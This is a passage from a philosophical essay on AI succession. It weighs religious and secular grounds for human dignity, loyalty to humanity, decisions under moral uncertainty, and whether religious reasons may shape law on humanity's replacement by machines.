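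Gleason has a different worry, which he takes from the theologian George Lindbeck, that a translator may keep the meaning of a religious word but lose its power to motivate. A word like "sin" moves Christians to act because they also confess, forgive and tell the story of the crucifixion. Habermas thinks unbelievers already have the relevant intuitions and that religious speech can uncover them. He says anyone who listens to Martin Luther King understands what King means. That seems true of King's demand for justice, but it is much less clear that most people have an unrecognized intuition about whether humanity should continue for ever.

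In the debate over AI succession, the most important thing people lose without belief in God is an objection that holds even if everyone consents. Equal dignity gives people claims against one another, but people can waive many of these claims. If everyone freely agreed to Shiller's gradual decline, it is hard to see whose dignity it would violate. A believer can say that God also has a claim, which humans cannot waive for him. Similarly, two tenants who agree to knock down the house they share still need the landlord's permission, though their agreement would normally be enough if there were no landlord.

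### Whether human rights need God

The American legal scholar Michael Perry doubts that human dignity can be defended on secular grounds. Perry (1994) says the idea of human rights rests on the conviction that every human being is sacred. In a 2006 article for Commonweal, he wrote that it was "far from clear" that this morality has a secular ground. Many secular thinkers accept what Williams called Nietzsche's thought, that there is no God and "no metaphysical order of any kind". Perry thinks they will struggle to explain why every human being has inherent dignity. Perry (2007) also criticises the secular ground proposed by John Finnis, a leading natural law philosopher.

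The atheist philosopher Erik Wielenberg answers that there can be a moral order without God. According to Moral Apologetics' *God and Cosmos, Chapter 4, Part II (Moral Value)*, he thinks people discover objective moral truths rather than invent them, and that a thing's moral properties depend on its other properties. Critics object that nothing would explain such truths. *Wielenberg on Moral Realism and Theism* (2010) sets out his reply that believers also need moral facts with no further explanation. A Christian may say that kindness is good because it resembles God, for example, but will find it hard to say what makes God good without treating some moral fact as basic. An atheist may then treat the badness of cruelty as basic too.

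This is a good reply to the claim that morality needs God, but it does not show that human beings in particular have special worth. If worth depends on other properties, the problem of marginal cases returns, and a machine with the right properties would have worth too. Wielenberg could treat the worth of every human being as a basic truth, but Shiller could then treat the importance of well-being as one too, and neither could refute the other.

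Wolterstorff thinks Perry overlooks a distinction here. In Biola University's *Wolterstorff on Grounding Rights in the Golden Rule*, he accepts that secular thinkers can account for the rights of people capable of moral and rational agency, and doubts only that they can do so for humans who cannot function as persons. This concession matters more now that humans are compared with machines as well as animals, because an account that covers rational agents would also cover rational machines.

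### Loyalty to human beings

Williams offers an unbeliever a way to favour humans without claiming that they have any special worth. He thinks it is enough that "human beings matter more to us". Humans can have a reason to help someone because she is human, even if this is no reason from the universe's point of view. The philosopher Kieran Setiya's "Humanism" (2018) also defends giving moral importance to being human, against the charge that doing so is a prejudice like racism.

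Grau explains why Williams thought the comparison with racism was misleading. Racists who try to justify themselves usually cite something other than race, such as a supposed difference in intelligence, and their claim turns out to be false. People who care about human rights don't usually cite anything beyond being human. They could mention language or culture, but they may value these partly because they are human traits, so the explanation would be circular.

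Williams also noticed that oppressed groups of people eventually speak for themselves and demand better treatment, but animals never will. He concluded that the only question about animals is how humans should treat them. This difference may not hold for machines, which already speak. If a machine sincerely objected to its treatment, humans could not settle the question among themselves as they do with animals.

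Loyalty to humans does well on the test of coverage, because the woman without language is plainly a human being and nobody has to prove that she has a soul. It also excludes most machines, though perhaps not an android raised in a human family. On the test of reason, it resembles a parent's loyalty to her child, which is more than a bare preference but gives outsiders no reason to share it. A machine could be just as loyal to other machines without making any mistake. A believer makes a stronger claim, because if God has entrusted the earth to human beings, machines should respect that too, as God expects Iblis to honour Adam in the Qur'an.

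The two kinds of reason also differ in strength. Williams compared humans who resist his well-meaning aliens to a people defending its culture against another group that wants to dominate or absorb it. This comparison gives humans a reasonable justification for resisting a takeover, and a better one than self-interest. The justification is weaker when nobody is attacking. If all the members of a small community decided, without any pressure, to bring up their children in a neighbouring people's language, outsiders might be sorry when the old language died out, but it would be odd to accuse the parents of wronging anyone.

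Williams thinks people's reasons depend on what they already care about. He therefore cannot easily argue, as others might, that people still owe loyalty after they stop feeling it, in the way that a deserter is still disloyal if he no longer cares about his country. Grau points out that imagination and reflection can change what people care about, so a man who is indifferent to humanity may still have a reason to value it, if thinking harder would lead him to care about it. But if no amount of honest thought would change his mind, he has no such reason on Williams's view. If everyone were like him, loyalty would give nobody a reason to keep humanity going.

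In practice, some people would probably disagree. Shiller would not let anyone stop a couple from having children, so humanity could survive through the loyal minority. They would have no obvious way to show that the others had done wrong. A believer could appeal to God's claim, but only if God wants human life to continue, which many of the religious grounds do not establish.

### Acting on a small chance that the believers are right

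An unbeliever is rarely certain that religion is false. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask what people should do when they don't know which moral view is correct, and one common proposal is to treat this like any other risk. Suppose a woman gives a 95 per cent chance to Shiller's view and a 5 per cent chance to the view that replacing humanity would be a grave wrong, even if everyone consented. She counts keeping humanity as zero. If Shiller is right, replacement would be a gain of 100 units. If the other view is right, it would be a loss of *L* units. The expected value of replacement is then:

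0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × *L* = 95 − 0.05*L*

| Loss if replacement is a grave wrong (*L*) | Expected value of replacement |
|---|---|
| 100 | +90 |
| 1,900 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −405 |

She should therefore reject replacement if she thinks the wrong would be more than nineteen times as bad as the gain would be good. If she gave the religious view only a 1 per cent chance, the wrong would have to be more than ninety-nine times as bad. A successionist can also argue that the gain would be larger. If the successors would be a thousand times better off, making the gain 100,000 units, the loss would have to exceed 1.9 million units at a 5 per cent chance.

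The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to say where the numbers should come from. Shiller measures well-being, whereas someone who thinks replacement is forbidden may not be measuring anything. The woman could look for an act that both views condemn, such as murdering one innocent person, and use it as a common unit. But she would still have to decide how many murders would be as bad as a peaceful extinction in which nobody was murdered. Two careful people could give very different answers, with no way to tell from the calculation who was right.

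The case for caution is stronger if humanity can wait. Suppose that waiting a century would lose one unit of value if Shiller is right, and that people would then know which view was correct. Waiting would be worth 0.95 × 99, or 94.05, so *L* would only have to exceed 19, instead of 1,900, for waiting to be better than replacing humanity now. Expecting philosophers to settle the question in a century is optimistic, and if people learned nothing, the delay would only be a loss. But because extinction, unlike delay, is irreversible, even a small chance of learning something counts in favour of waiting.

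If the loss were infinite, none of these numbers would matter. Five per cent of infinity is infinite, as is any smaller fraction, so the woman would have to reject replacement however unlikely she thought the religious view and however great the gain. She would also have to give up any other project that might lead to replacement, however small the chance, and that might include most of computer science. A religious successionist could also claim that God wants the machines to take over and that refusing would be an infinite loss too. She would then be subtracting infinity from infinity, which has no definite answer. Blaise Pascal's wager, that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite, has a similar problem with rival gods.

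Catholics who call human dignity infinite need not accept any of this, because the phrase can mean a limit on how people may treat one another rather than an amount of value. They already act as if it means a limit. A Catholic drives to work despite a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian, and his Church does not object, but he would not shoot at a rustling bush if there were a 5 per cent chance that a child was behind it. He can respect the limit by refusing substantial risks of crossing it, without letting every remote risk outweigh everything else. On this reading, infinite dignity does not give an unbeliever a large number to enter for *L* when people merely decide to have fewer children.

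### Religious reasons and the law

A reason that rightly persuades one citizen may be a poor basis for a law that binds everyone. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that citizens have a moral duty, though not a legal one, to give each other reasons that people of different beliefs could accept. In his view, they may argue from religion at any time, so long as they eventually give political reasons that are enough on their own to support the same policy.

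Wolterstorff objects that many believers feel obliged to base their decisions about justice on their faith. He would let even legislators rely on religious arguments. He thinks citizens who lose a vote can accept the result without agreeing with it, unless they find it "truly appalling". In *Religion in the Public Sphere*, Habermas accepts Wolterstorff's point about ordinary citizens and would let them speak in purely religious terms if they cannot find secular ones. But he thinks only secular reasons should count in parliaments, courts and ministries, because otherwise a religious majority could impose its will on people who have no way to assess its arguments. He would even let the leader of a parliament strike religious justifications from the official record. In return, he thinks secular citizens should help translate religious arguments into secular terms and be open to learning from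 them.

The Italian philosopher Paolo Flores d'Arcais thinks this is too generous. *Comment* reports his view that argument is unlikely to change the mind of someone who believes human life is sacred because God created it in his image. That may be so, but many secular people are just as attached to human rights. *Two-way Translation* (Waldron, 2012) examines a declaration in which American evangelicals used openly Christian language to call for an absolute ban on torture. An atheist could support the same ban, and nobody would think better of her for being willing to drop it after losing a debate.

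How much this dispute matters depends on the law in question. A law that kept judges and ministers human would easily satisfy Rawls, because citizens of any faith or none have reason to want rulers they can understand, question and remove. A ban on research that might create conscious machines could also have secular support, including from people who worry about how humans would treat the machines. A law against voluntary decline would be much harder to justify, because the state would have to put pressure on people to have children, and the only reason it could give many citizens would depend on a God they don't believe in. A government could still refuse to organise or pay for humanity's replacement.

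A state would not need a religious reason to refuse AI succession. Wolterstorff warns that people notice religious arguments at once, while "comprehensive secular perspectives will go undetected", and Habermas agrees that a secular worldview should count for no more in law than a religious one. The belief that the universe is progressing towards greater intelligence is a secular worldview, and the belief that only well-being finally matters is arguably one too. If laws may not rest on religious doctrine, they may not rest on these beliefs either, and successionists would need reasons that citizens who want humanity to continue could accept.
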